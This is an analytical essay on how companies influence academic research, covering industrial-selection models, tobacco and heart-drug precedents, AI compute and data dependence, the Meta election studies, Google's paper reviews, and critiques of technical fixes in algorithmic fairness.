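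Holman and Bruner took the idea from a medical disaster. Irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so cardiologists in the 1970s reasoned that drugs which suppressed the irregular beats would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this, warned that the drugs could make the problem worse and that most patients needed no treatment. The researchers around him limited treatment to high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether patients died, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more enthusiastic, measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

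Drug companies went to researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs, where one speaker argued that counting deaths was "unreasonably expensive". Researchers with other views attended but did not present. The quick measure gradually became the default, even among cardiologists who took no company money. Winkle later noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. The companies then cancelled his contracts. Morganroth used the same methods before and after he took company money.

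In 1989 a large randomised trial that did count deaths found that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands. Many company-funded researchers helped lead that trial, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies had bought them.

To check that the result did not depend on hidden corruption, Holman and Bruner simulated a field of 20 researchers who cannot be corrupted. Each researcher chooses between no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, and a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. In each round, they test the option they believe is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with. Their methods differ, and some consistently overstate the drug's success rate. Occasionally a researcher leaves and a newcomer copies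 somebody's method, most often that of a productive researcher. The company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method favors the drug by more than a set margin.

In Holman and Bruner's model, even a little company money made the group noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer, and more money lowered the chance further. When every researcher used the same method, the company had nobody to select, so its money had no such effect. But differences in method also led the group to wrong answers when there was no company, so the model gives no reason to think that a field without sponsors would get everything right.

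They also added a public funder, modelled on the National Science Foundation, that supported the most productive researchers. This made the bias worse, because company money had helped its recipients to qualify. The public funder reduced the bias only when it ignored company-funded work in judging applicants' productivity. The model leaves out much of what protects real science, since its researchers accept each other's data without arguing about method and no decisive trial ever settles the question. It shows that honest researchers can produce a biased field, but not how often this happens.

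### A worked example

In a hypothetical field, 100 laboratories study whether a product does harm. Fifty use a method that finds harm in 70% of studies, and fifty use one that finds it in 30%. Each laboratory publishes two papers a year. A sponsor then pays the second group enough to double its output. Later, new laboratories replace all the old ones and adopt each method in proportion to the number of papers that used it. The sponsor keeps funding laboratories that use the second method on the same terms.

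| Stage | Labs using 70% method | Labs using 30% method | Papers a year | Papers finding harm | Share finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sponsor | 50 | 50 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Sponsor doubles the second group's output | 50 | 50 | 300 | 130 | 43% |
| New labs replace the old ones | 33 | 67 | 333 | 127 | 38% |
| New labs replace those | 20 | 80 | 360 | 124 | 34% |

No laboratory changed its method or its findings. The number of papers finding harm rose from 100 to 130, so the sponsor could truthfully say that its money had produced more research on the dangers of its product. The field would not recover if the sponsor stopped paying after the first replacement. The share of papers finding harm would return to 43% and stay there, because two-thirds of the laboratories would by then use the 30% method.

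The example does not establish which method is right. If the 30% method is better, the sponsor has improved the literature, even though it acted out of self-interest. The heart-drug case is persuasive because a later trial settled the question by counting deaths. It is hard to imagine a trial that would settle as clearly whether a recommendation system damages democracy.

The table's numbers also make the theory look stronger than the evidence supports. In the second row the sponsor pays for a third of all papers, whereas about 10% of the AI papers that Gnewuch and Ruas counted acknowledged company funding. If sponsored papers made up 10% of all papers and all came from laboratories using the 30% method, the share finding harm would fall from 50% to 48%, and to 46% after one replacement of laboratories. Companies support more papers than authors acknowledge, but nobody has shown that they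 choose recipients nearly that consistently.

### Industrial distraction

A company may also prefer that people study something else. For years Coca-Cola has funded and publicised research on the health benefits of exercise. Critics complain that good research on exercise draws attention to inactivity as a cause of obesity and away from soft drinks. They have not generally accused the researchers of fraud or poor work. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) gave this technique its name. The tobacco industry also used it, promoting research on asbestos and air pollution, which do cause lung disease.

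O'Connor and Freeborn argue that distraction can mislead a perfectly rational reader. In one of their examples, the reader starts out 60% confident that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 40% confident that inactivity does. Learning that obesity is rising makes both explanations more likely, and confidence in the drinks explanation goes up to about 77%. If the reader then becomes certain that inactivity leads to obesity, confidence in the drinks explanation falls to about 63%, because inactivity already accounts for part of the rise. Statisticians call this "explaining away". (The reader still ends up slightly more suspicious of the drinks than at the start, so the effect is milder than the word "distraction" suggests.)

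O'Connor and Freeborn argue that true facts about exercise can still leave people worse informed, because the company supplies plenty about exercise and too little about soda, and picks causes that the public was not already thinking about. Their argument is fair, but it places the fault in missing research, which somebody could correct by paying for more work on soft drinks without discouraging any work on exercise. They also acknowledge that scientists' values or journalists' incentives can produce the same imbalance by accident, so a lopsided literature does not prove that a company planned it.

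Sponsors with opposing interests can partly offset each other's influence on a field. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry funded research linking heart disease to fat, while egg and dairy groups funded research linking it to sugar.

Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% of the food industry-sponsored projects they studied concerned physical inactivity and 10% concerned highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. The difference is in the direction O'Connor and Freeborn would expect, but we would need the same percentages for publicly funded projects before attributing all of it to the sponsors. Fabbri's team also reviewed 36 articles on corporate influence over research agendas in various fields. In 19 of them, industry tended to favour questions about things companies could sell, according to a summary by the University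 of Sydney (2018).

O'Connor and her co-authors apply the idea to social media in *The risks of industry influence in tech research*. They claim that platform companies have moved research away from the design of their products and towards the behaviour of users. By their account, a 2015 Facebook study attributed polarisation more to users than to the algorithm. Later industry research suggested that some of the harm people experience from social media comes from their negative beliefs about it. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false posts. Someone who reads mainly this literature might conclude that platforms need to correct their users' behaviour but not their ranking systems.

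The examples fit the claim, but they were chosen by people who already believed it. Researchers had another reason to study users, since the data that companies released described users and not the platform's inner workings. Some of this research would exist under any sponsor, because users do choose what to share. Testing the claim requires counting how often funded and unfunded researchers study each topic.

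O'Connor and Freeborn describe a variant in which a company promotes a remedy for a harm instead of pointing to another cause of it. Cigarette makers sold filters as a way to smoke more safely, and the sugar industry publicised research into a vaccine against tooth decay. O'Connor and Freeborn note that this variant usually depends on false or exaggerated claims, since a company with a remedy that worked would not need propaganda. Critics can therefore apply it to computing only to a limited extent, because some remedies there do work.

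### Writing for the sponsor

Besides companies choosing which researchers to fund, researchers may change what they propose in order to win funding. A professor who wants a company award can read the call for proposals and the list of past winners, guess which questions would be unwelcome, and leave them out. The company then has no unwelcome proposal to reject and may never learn what the professor would have preferred to study.

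Abdalla and Abdalla argue that a company's funding can shift a field even if the company has no wish to manipulate anyone. If the people awarding the money see ethics as a problem to solve technically, an applicant who disagrees still has a reason to write the proposal that way. Tobacco companies made their preferences much plainer. The people in charge of their funding, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. At Google, employees writing about certain topics had to consult the policy and public relations teams. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that university proposals may go through similar checks, but they offer no evidence.

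This is probably the most common of the mechanisms and the hardest to document, because research questions that nobody proposes leave no record. Scholars who have studied commercial ties disagree about whether those ties have skewed university research. Asking researchers is not much help, because people in surveys and interviews may overlook influences on their own choices, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cautions. *The 'snowball effect'*, a 2021 study of alcohol-industry funding early in researchers' careers, notes that there is little research on how scientists decide whether to seek industry money.

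Professors also tailor proposals to public agencies. A chemist might add a paragraph on AI to please the National Science Foundation, for example. The foundation has its own priorities and fashions, but unlike a technology company, it does not sell the products whose harms the applicant might want to investigate.

### The tobacco comparison

The history behind Abdalla and Abdalla's comparison with tobacco begins in the early 1950s, when *Reader's Digest* reported research linking smoking to lung cancer to a mass readership and cigarette sales fell for the first time since the Depression. The tobacco companies accepted the research in private. In 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that reached an estimated 43 million readers. In it, their presidents called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to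 every other consideration in our business" and promised to cooperate with those who protected it.

They also set up a committee to fund independent scientists, which in 1964 became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it reported having spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Distinguished scientists advised it and much of the research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco.

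In his 2018 testimony to Congress, Mark Zuckerberg admitted that Facebook had not done enough to prevent abuse. Abdalla and Abdalla regard this testimony as the modern equivalent of the tobacco industry's Frank Statement. They then compare the technology and tobacco industries on four aims that they found in the literature on tobacco.

The first aim is to look socially responsible. Tobacco companies' lawyers showed a Mississippi jury a list of the universities and medical schools that the Council had supported, and Google has advertised how many papers on responsible AI it releases. These are much alike as publicity, but Google's papers were at least about the subject in dispute, while the Council mostly paid for research on other things.

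The evidence that industry influences universities' own decisions is thin. With tobacco, a president of the University of Toronto was also a director of a large tobacco company. For tech, Abdalla and Abdalla point to the Vector Institute, an AI centre in Toronto that gets about a third of its money from industry and has had the heads of companies' AI branches on its faculty. They say it has kept largely quiet about ethical problems its funders cause, but concede that the funding may not be the reason.

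Tobacco companies pursued the third aim, influence over scientists' questions, by funding research into whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. When they could not shift the blame, they paid for basic cancer biology. Two of them also worked with politicians to cut off federal funding for Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed them. The main evidence on the tech side is Google's instruction to its own employees about tone.

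The last aim is to find academics whom a company can use. As part of Project Whitecoat, from which *The Grey Hoodie Project* takes its name, Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no tobacco connections who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla report that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, received advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. Stronger evidence, though from a single dispute, emerged while they were revising their paper. In a leaked document, Google set out a plan to use "academic allies" to resist European competition rules for digital advertising, according to a 2021 New Statesman interview with Mohamed Abdalla.

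The lawsuits that exposed tobacco companies' intentions led to the release of over 70 million pages of the industry's internal documents. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* points out that without these documents, nobody could examine how the companies arranged for research that supported their lobbying. Leaks and lawsuits have exposed some tech company documents, but nothing comparable on how the companies fund academics. This lack of evidence weakens any charge that Big Tech has a strategy, but industrial selection can shift a field without one.

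Tech products also differ from cigarettes. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that most people think Big Tech has done more good than harm, and that it is easier to point to a smoker's death than to show that a recommendation algorithm has hurt society. Tobacco companies also shared an overriding interest in selling cigarettes, whereas tech companies often compete, so a paper that damages Facebook's reputation may benefit Apple. Tech companies are more likely to agree about a law that would restrict all of them, so the comparison with tobacco should hold best for research bearing on such laws.

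Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. Early readers had told them that peer review would protect the field, and they found that people thought harder about conflicts of interest once tobacco came up, although academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". The comparison is a good reply to the early readers even without the gut reaction, because public health also has peer review and did not regard it as a sufficient defence against tobacco money. But disgust at cigarette companies is not evidence about Google, and it may lead readers to stop asking for evidence.

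The drug industry would be a less inflammatory comparison and, in most respects, a closer one. Its products do much good and it pays for research that doctors need, but the studies it sponsors still favour the sponsor. Critics should worry most about the kind of harm seen in the heart-drug case, where companies backed a reasonable method, honest researchers adopted it, and the field took years to discover that it was measuring the wrong thing.

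## Dependence on company computers, data and permission

A company can influence research that it doesn't pay for if the researchers need something only it can provide. In AI this is usually compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. In research on social media it is records of what users saw. Whittaker built the best-known version of this criticism around AI in *The Steep Cost of Capture*. She had run a research group at Google and helped organise a staff walkout there before she left in 2019. Her argument has four steps:

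1. The celebrated advances in AI over the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and compute, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs.
2. A handful of large technology companies hold that data and compute.
3. Academics who want to do the work their field values must therefore go through those companies, which gives the companies influence over what they study.
4. Companies under pressure from regulators have reason to sideline their critics, so critical researchers are in a precarious position, and the public may lose what they would have found out.

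In a later social media thread, Whittaker wrote more bluntly that academics can either "pay retail" for access, which no university can afford at the largest scale, or get it free or at a discount by "yoking [themselves] to Big Tech" through a joint appointment or a job.

### Did the progress come from scale?

Whittaker's history starts with AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*. AlexNet supports her view that progress depended on data and computing power, but not that big technology companies controlled them. Its basic methods were decades old, but more labelled photographs had become available and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that now do most AI computing, had become faster. Academics had assembled the photographs, and three researchers at the University of Toronto trained the program on two GPUs made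 for video games.

The concentration came later. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) reports that Google spent less than $1,000 in 2017 to build its first transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, and almost $200 million in 2023 to build Gemini Ultra. Gemini Ultra's cost fits Whittaker's argument, but the first transformer is a problem for it, because the transformer was a new, cheap technique that seems to count as a scientific breakthrough.

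Better methods have also kept reducing the compute needed for a given result. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its 2024 model V3 cost about $5.6 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. That is a small fraction of Gemini Ultra's cost, but still too much for most universities. In the states that a federal programme helps to compete for grants, the median major research university spent $6.1 million on all its computing research in 2024, according to Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

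So Whittaker's first step is too strong as she states it. Her conclusion could still hold without it, because companies also make many of the improvements in method and can keep them secret. Academics may therefore need companies for their know-how as much as for their computers. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four had open-source code.

### Who builds the models and who hires the graduates

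Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The research group Epoch AI keeps a broader list of notable models, which it selects for their performance, historical importance or citations. Of the 95 models on the list from 2025, companies alone built 87, universities alone built one, and companies and universities built five together.

OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 models on that list, so "a handful" is a fair description of the top of it. The full list includes at least 15 companies, and Chinese developers contributed 30 of the models. A researcher who falls out with one company can often turn to a rival, which weakens any single company's hold, though this doesn't help someone who studies that company's own product.

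Companies also hire many of the people who could do the work elsewhere. According to beSpacific's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, MIT research found that 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Companies' hiring of AI professors rose eightfold from 2006. The newest figures, which Stanford HAI takes from an annual survey of US and Canadian departments, show a reversal.

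| Year | New AI PhDs to industry | To academia | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

The shares leave out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other position. Companies hired only slightly more graduates in 2024 than in 2022, while the number staying in academia nearly doubled. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the story of a "brain drain".

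Companies may be taking the researchers universities most want to keep. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 paper that modelled careers using nearly seven million publications. Researchers who were about five years into their careers and among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Because the two groups differ in both career length and citations, the comparison makes the gap look as wide as possible. Even a hundredfold difference can mean few departures if veterans hardly ever leave.

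### What a university laboratory can do

A 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite found that a typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs at a time, and that 85% of these researchers have no budget for cloud computing. Nur Ahmed, who led the MIT research on doctorates, said many researchers he spoke to "had abandoned certain research trajectories" because they could not compete with industry.

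Yet four GPUs are enough to publish at the best conferences. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. Such papers grew from 2% of those accepted at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Counting a few hundred rejected or withdrawn papers as well, 4,851 had a senior author at a university and 1,425 had one in industry. The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. (The mean was 46, because a few projects used enormous numbers.)

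Academics can therefore do plenty of work that their field values. But only 13% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Nearly all the rest adapted or studied models that somebody else had trained. The sample also leaves out the abandoned projects Ahmed heard about, because it contains only finished papers.

It isn't clear how much the shortage of compute holds academics back. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and found that a lack of talent limited their choice of projects more than a lack of compute did. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers, but the survey predates the current generation of models. Hao and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more processing power drew more citations, but those institutions also have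 more famous researchers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of language-processing papers, takes the opposing view.

### Open-weight models

Llama models appeared most often in Hao and colleagues' sample. Meta releases them with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run the models on their own machines and modify them. This is the best answer to Whittaker's worry about critics, because a company cannot take back copies people have already downloaded, and someone who publishes a damning paper about Llama can keep using it.

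Whittaker, David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West replied to this argument in a 2024 article in *Nature*. In the abstract, which *AI Infrastructure* (2025) reproduces, they accept that the most open systems allow some oversight and experimentation but argue that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. Companies train most open-weight models, and each company decides whether to release its next one. Openness helps less with research on products, because researchers can't learn from Llama's weights how a rival's chatbot treats its users or how Meta has set up its own.

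Developers have also been moving towards controlled access. The most common release method in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 notable models, was an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Researchers can't inspect such a model, and they can't repeat an experiment once the developer retires the model. *After the Award* (2026), a paper on academic access to leading models, cites access programmes for researchers run by OpenAI and Anthropic.

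Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, studied 104,226 scientific papers that cite foundation models. Among papers that used or built on a model, the share relying on open weights, which researchers can download, fell from 95.8% in 2018–2022 to 91.8% in 2023–2025. In computer science, the share of papers with an industry co-author fell from 19.2% to 9.1%. They infer that companies' influence is moving from collaboration to infrastructure. Dependence on closed models was still the exception, but it was growing fastest in poorer countries, where the share of papers using API-only models rose from 0.4% to 10%.

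The same paper tests whether free cloud credits steer researchers towards closed models, as one would expect if credits work only on the provider's platform. Papers acknowledging credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use open weights. The gap fell by about half when Trišović and Sivaloganathan controlled for model size, and among papers with complete information on authors' countries it shrank to 1.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits. Donated hardware and time on shared supercomputers, which can run any model, were associated with slightly more use of open weights.

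Whittaker also doubts that academics need this access. She regards much of the excitement about AI as marketing and objects to governments paying for academics to use company clouds. Many scientists evidently disagree, since the number of papers a year in Trišović and Sivaloganathan's sample roughly tripled between the two periods. Scientists may be following a fashion, but it is no longer plausible that they have found no use for the technology.

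### Social Science One

Researchers cannot use open-weight models to find out what Facebook showed its users. The Social Science One programme was set up in 2018 to fulfil Mark Zuckerberg's promise to independent academics, but researchers who joined waited almost two years for the data.

Several papers had already used the data when Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino spotted a gap in 2021 by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published. Nearly half of the users who should have been covered were missing, in a way connected with users' political preferences. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. In *The risks of industry influence in tech research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and two co-authors see no sign that the company left them out on purpose. They point out that a company has little incentive to share data promptly and correctly, and that outsiders generally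 have no way to check what they receive.

### The Meta election studies

The most ambitious collaboration so far grew out of Social Science One. In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) approached two academics who already had ties to the company, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. They could choose their academic colleagues, but only from people who had taken part in Social Science One. This resembles industrial selection because the company had already approved that pool, although nobody has shown that it picked people for their views.

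The team studied how Facebook and Instagram affected users around that year's US presidential election. In one experiment, it showed consenting users the newest posts first instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. Over three months, these users saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Other experiments removed reshared posts or reduced the number of posts from like-minded sources, also with little effect on attitudes. *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023.

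Meta approved every experimental design, and only its staff could handle the raw data. The project had appointed an outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who called the arrangement "independence by permission". He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think the project was a model for future work with companies. He found that academics can't ask for data if they don't know the company has it.

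It later came out that, during the study, Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content users saw on its platforms. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors compare this to installing air filters in factories only while somebody measures the pollution. They add that the study's team had not disclosed the measures when it published, so reviewers and editors could not take them into account.

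The emergency measures do not invalidate the comparison between the two feeds in the autumn of 2020, but the ranked feed in the experiment was not the one Meta normally ran. If the usual algorithm promotes more harmful material, the experiment understated the difference between ranking posts and showing the newest first. The result is therefore weaker evidence about Facebook in an ordinary month than many readers would assume. Meta executives had told reporters before the election that they had emergency measures ready, but that disclosed far less than a paper listing the 63 changes would have.

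The researchers defended their work by noting that they had registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the results. They offered this as assurance that they "didn't hide any of the results". They took no pay from Meta, and the academic leads had final say over the papers' content. They also reported departures from their plans, including about three dozen in one study.

These protections make it harder for a team to bury an inconvenient result. They would have done nothing about the temporary measures, because registration binds the people who write the plan, and Meta could change its platform without changing the plan. Even entirely honest academics could therefore lack control over the conditions of their own experiment.

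A newer Meta programme, with the nonprofit Center for Open Science, restricts research questions more openly. Four laboratories get data on teenagers' use of Instagram but may not ask which posts the teenagers saw or shared. Meta's own researchers have studied this, and found that posts related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. An outside team with data only on how long and how often teenagers use the app could miss this kind of harm.

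### Collecting data without permission

Researchers can try to gather the data themselves. The NYU Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them and how it had targeted them. Facebook told the project to stop in October 2020, and in August 2021 it disabled the accounts of researchers on the team, which also cut off their access to its official tools. (Bak-Coleman and his co-authors write that Facebook sued the project. It threatened action but did not go to court.)

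Facebook objected on privacy grounds, arguing that the extension collected information about people who had never agreed to take part. It also argued that a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obliged it to act. The researchers replied that they collected advertisements, not private posts, and that the names in their data belonged to advertisers. An FTC official then wrote to the company that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for research in the public interest. Privacy was a real concern after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but Facebook's legal justification was wrong, and the project it shut out had been finding political advertisements that Facebook had failed to label as political.

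Other platforms have become harder to study too. Meta has closed CrowdTangle, a tool many academics used to follow public posts, and X has ended affordable access for researchers. X told some of them to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month. It also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used scraped data to report a rise in hate speech after Elon Musk bought the company.

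Even researchers with permission work under terms that can bias their results. Platforms commonly require them to delete their copies of any post the platform has removed. The rule protects users who want something forgotten, but it also removes the worst abuse from the data, so researchers who follow it will underestimate how much abuse there was. Researchers in Europe now have some legal rights to platform data, which may make them less dependent on such terms.

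### Permission to publish

Scientists inside the companies have the data and computing power, but they need approval to publish. In 2020, a senior Google manager reviewing a paper on recommendation systems told its authors to "strike a positive tone". According to journalists who saw the internal correspondence, the manager added that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges", and the authors removed all references to Google products. That year Google also introduced an extra review for sensitive topics, such as the analysis of faces and the classification of people by race, gender or politics.

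The best-known dispute began a few weeks before those documents came out. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had worked with Google colleagues and two linguists at the University of Washington on a paper about the risks of large language models. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and on what grounds, and said she would arrange a date to leave if the company would not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She says she never resigned and that Google fired her, and critics usually report the firing as fact.

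Google said the paper fell short of its standards. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, told staff that the authors had submitted it for review a day before the deadline, although the company required two weeks. He also said that it ignored recent research on making large models more efficient and less biased. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had told colleagues that their diversity work was achieving nothing. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google had often approved papers at short notice. Authors also normally add missing citations in revision, and conference reviewers could have asked for them.

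The paper came out at FAccT in March 2021. Emily Bender, one of its two University of Washington authors, did not need Google's consent to publish it. The case is strong evidence that a company can make work difficult for a critic on its own staff, but only indirect evidence about professors. It is most relevant to professors with joint posts and to students who hope to work at a company later. Gebru later founded an independent institute with $3.7 million from the MacArthur and Ford foundations and three other charitable funders, according to Biometric Update. Her institute shows that a critic can find other support, though few researchers are as well known as she was.

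Companies can also withhold research that outsiders don't know exists. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents that they said showed the company suppressing research on risks to children. Meta said any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. Without the underlying records, outsiders can't tell whether this was suppression or compliance with privacy rules.

### Research that needs the company

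Defenders of collaboration say that without imperfect access there would often be no research at all. Only Meta could change the feeds of tens of thousands of people and connect the results to its own records. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors severely criticise the election studies, but they do not want academics and companies to separate completely. They agree that collaboration can give academics data they could not otherwise get and help turn academic findings into better products. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* cites a 2005 study in which academics with industry funding published more and said the funding let them pursue more novel and interesting topics.

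This is a good reason to cooperate with companies, but it doesn't justify every condition they set. Meta had to supply the data for its election studies, but it could have included researchers it hadn't already worked with and told the team about the 63 measures. Some experiments also need less cooperation than companies suggest. A browser extension can rearrange a volunteer's feed as well as record it. Researchers have done this on X without the company's help, although with far fewer people than Meta could reach.

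*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) suggests that universities stop competing with companies at the frontier of AI and concentrate on judging the quality of research and acting as a counterweight to private interests. It notes that cheap AI tools have made sophisticated analysis available to researchers who could never have afforded it. The proposed shift would solve much of the compute problem, since testing a model takes far less processing power than training one. But it would make access more important. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, but academics need the company's cooperation to examine the inside of a closed one.

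## What it means to treat a social harm as a technical problem

Academics with secure funding and their own computers can still ask questions that suit a company if they treat a social harm as a fault for engineers to repair. People argued about such repairs decades before Google existed. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who called them "technological fixes", recommended them.

### Weinberg's technical fix

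Alvin Weinberg ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) observed that solving a social problem means persuading many people to behave differently, while an engineering project depends on far fewer decisions. He proposed looking for "Quick Technological Fixes", inventions that would remove a social problem, or make it easier to resolve, without changing anyone's attitudes. For example, manufacturers can build cars that protect people who insist on driving drunk, and nuclear plants can desalinate seawater if Californians won't save water. He also credited the hydrogen bomb with doing more for peace than religious leaders had, because it frightened governments that no one had persuaded to behave morally.

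Most people now say *technical fix*, meaning a change to a device or program offered as the remedy for a problem that is also social or political.

Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, traces the idea through Weinberg's letters. One of Weinberg's first proposals came after the Watts riots in Los Angeles in August 1965, which began when police treated a Black motorist harshly. Two days after the riots ended, he wrote to a White House science adviser that riots seemed to come in the hottest weather, and suggested air-conditioning the slums. He estimated that this would cost $40 million for some 150,000 homes. In another letter he called the approach "superficial and possibly heartless" but thought it might work. The residents would probably have liked the air conditioners, but these would not have changed how the police treated them.

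Weinberg conceded that technological fixes tend to be incomplete, that they replace one social problem with another, and that technology "will never replace social engineering". He thought they would give slower reforms time to work, but he didn't explain why a government that had eased a problem would then spend money on its causes. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni also defended treating symptoms by technical means, in a 1968 article listed in Newberry's *Technological Fix*.

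### Solutionism

Weinberg also remarked that having a "crisp and beautiful technological solution" helps people focus on the problem it solves, which he seems to have thought an advantage. He doubted that anyone would have worried so much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not been available.

Treating a social harm as a technical problem means defining it so that technology can solve it. Evgeny Morozov called this habit *solutionism* and attacked it in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). One of his examples was an experimental kitchen bin that photographed what people threw away and posted the pictures on Facebook, so that their friends would shame them into recycling. The designers treated waste as a matter of individual motivation, which a camera can influence, and left out how much packaging shops sell.

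A technical fix is a particular remedy, whereas solutionism is a way of choosing problems. Someone who has studied a problem thoroughly may reasonably decide that a device is the best option, but a solutionist starts with the device. *The Techno-Pro Attitude* (Hill, 2024) defines solutionism more bluntly as the belief that every problem has a workable technical fix. Few people would admit to believing that, though the French policy institute Ifri (2025) says most of the technology industry's elite share a version of it. Morozov's version is harder to escape, because researchers can reject the general belief and still notice only the problems that suit their tools.

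Neither word covers every use of technology on a social problem. Police use breathalysers against drunk driving, but the remedy is a law, enforced by officers and courts and supported by a public that has come to despise drunk drivers. The breathalyser makes that remedy work better, whereas Weinberg's remedy could not exist without the crash-proof car.

### How a harm becomes a number

In computing, the best-developed version of this criticism concerns *algorithmic fairness*, the research field that defines and measures unequal treatment by automated decisions. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) starts from abstraction, the basic computing technique of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Programmers couldn't work without it, but Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness belongs to a whole institution,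 such as a court, and that a researcher who looks for it only in the software has drawn the system's boundary in the wrong place.

The main example is the risk score that some American courts use to help decide whom to jail before trial. Suppose people complain that judges jail too many poor and Black defendants. A researcher restates this as a measurable property of the scoring program, such as the gap between two groups' error rates. The researcher then writes an algorithm that shrinks the gap while losing as little accuracy as possible, and publishes the gap and the accuracy. The published work leaves out any part of the complaint that the researcher did not measure.

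The program produces a score, but a judge decides who goes to jail, and judges don't follow scores consistently. A guarantee that the racial gap will stay below some percentage holds only if the court applies the program's thresholds. A judge who overrides the score more often for one group can undo it. Selbst and colleagues call leaving the judge out of the analysis the "framing trap". Their "ripple effect trap" is overlooking how the tool changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a number because it looks rigorous, or a sentencing court may come to care more about dangerousness than rehabilitation because the program predicts only dangerousness.

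The "formalism trap" concerns how researchers define a social harm. As a rule of thumb, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law suspects a hiring test if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. If an employer hires 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio is 70%, so the agency would suspect the test. In court, the employer can still argue that the test is relevant to the job, and the applicants can point to a less discriminatory one that the employer refused to use. Some fairness researchers turned the ratio alone into a formal measure of bias because an algorithm can optimise it, unlike the arguments made in court.

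Programmers also like reusable code, so researchers build a definition of fairness as a module that fits any classifier. Selbst and colleagues call this the "portability trap", because a definition that suits one setting may not suit another. An employer who wrongly passes a weak applicant wastes an interview, whereas a court that wrongly rates someone as high risk may jail them. Finally, a researcher who starts from the technology never asks whether anyone should build it, which they call the "solutionism trap". They would ask this question first. For bail, they would compare a risk score with other policies, such as releasing people charged with non-violent offences by default.

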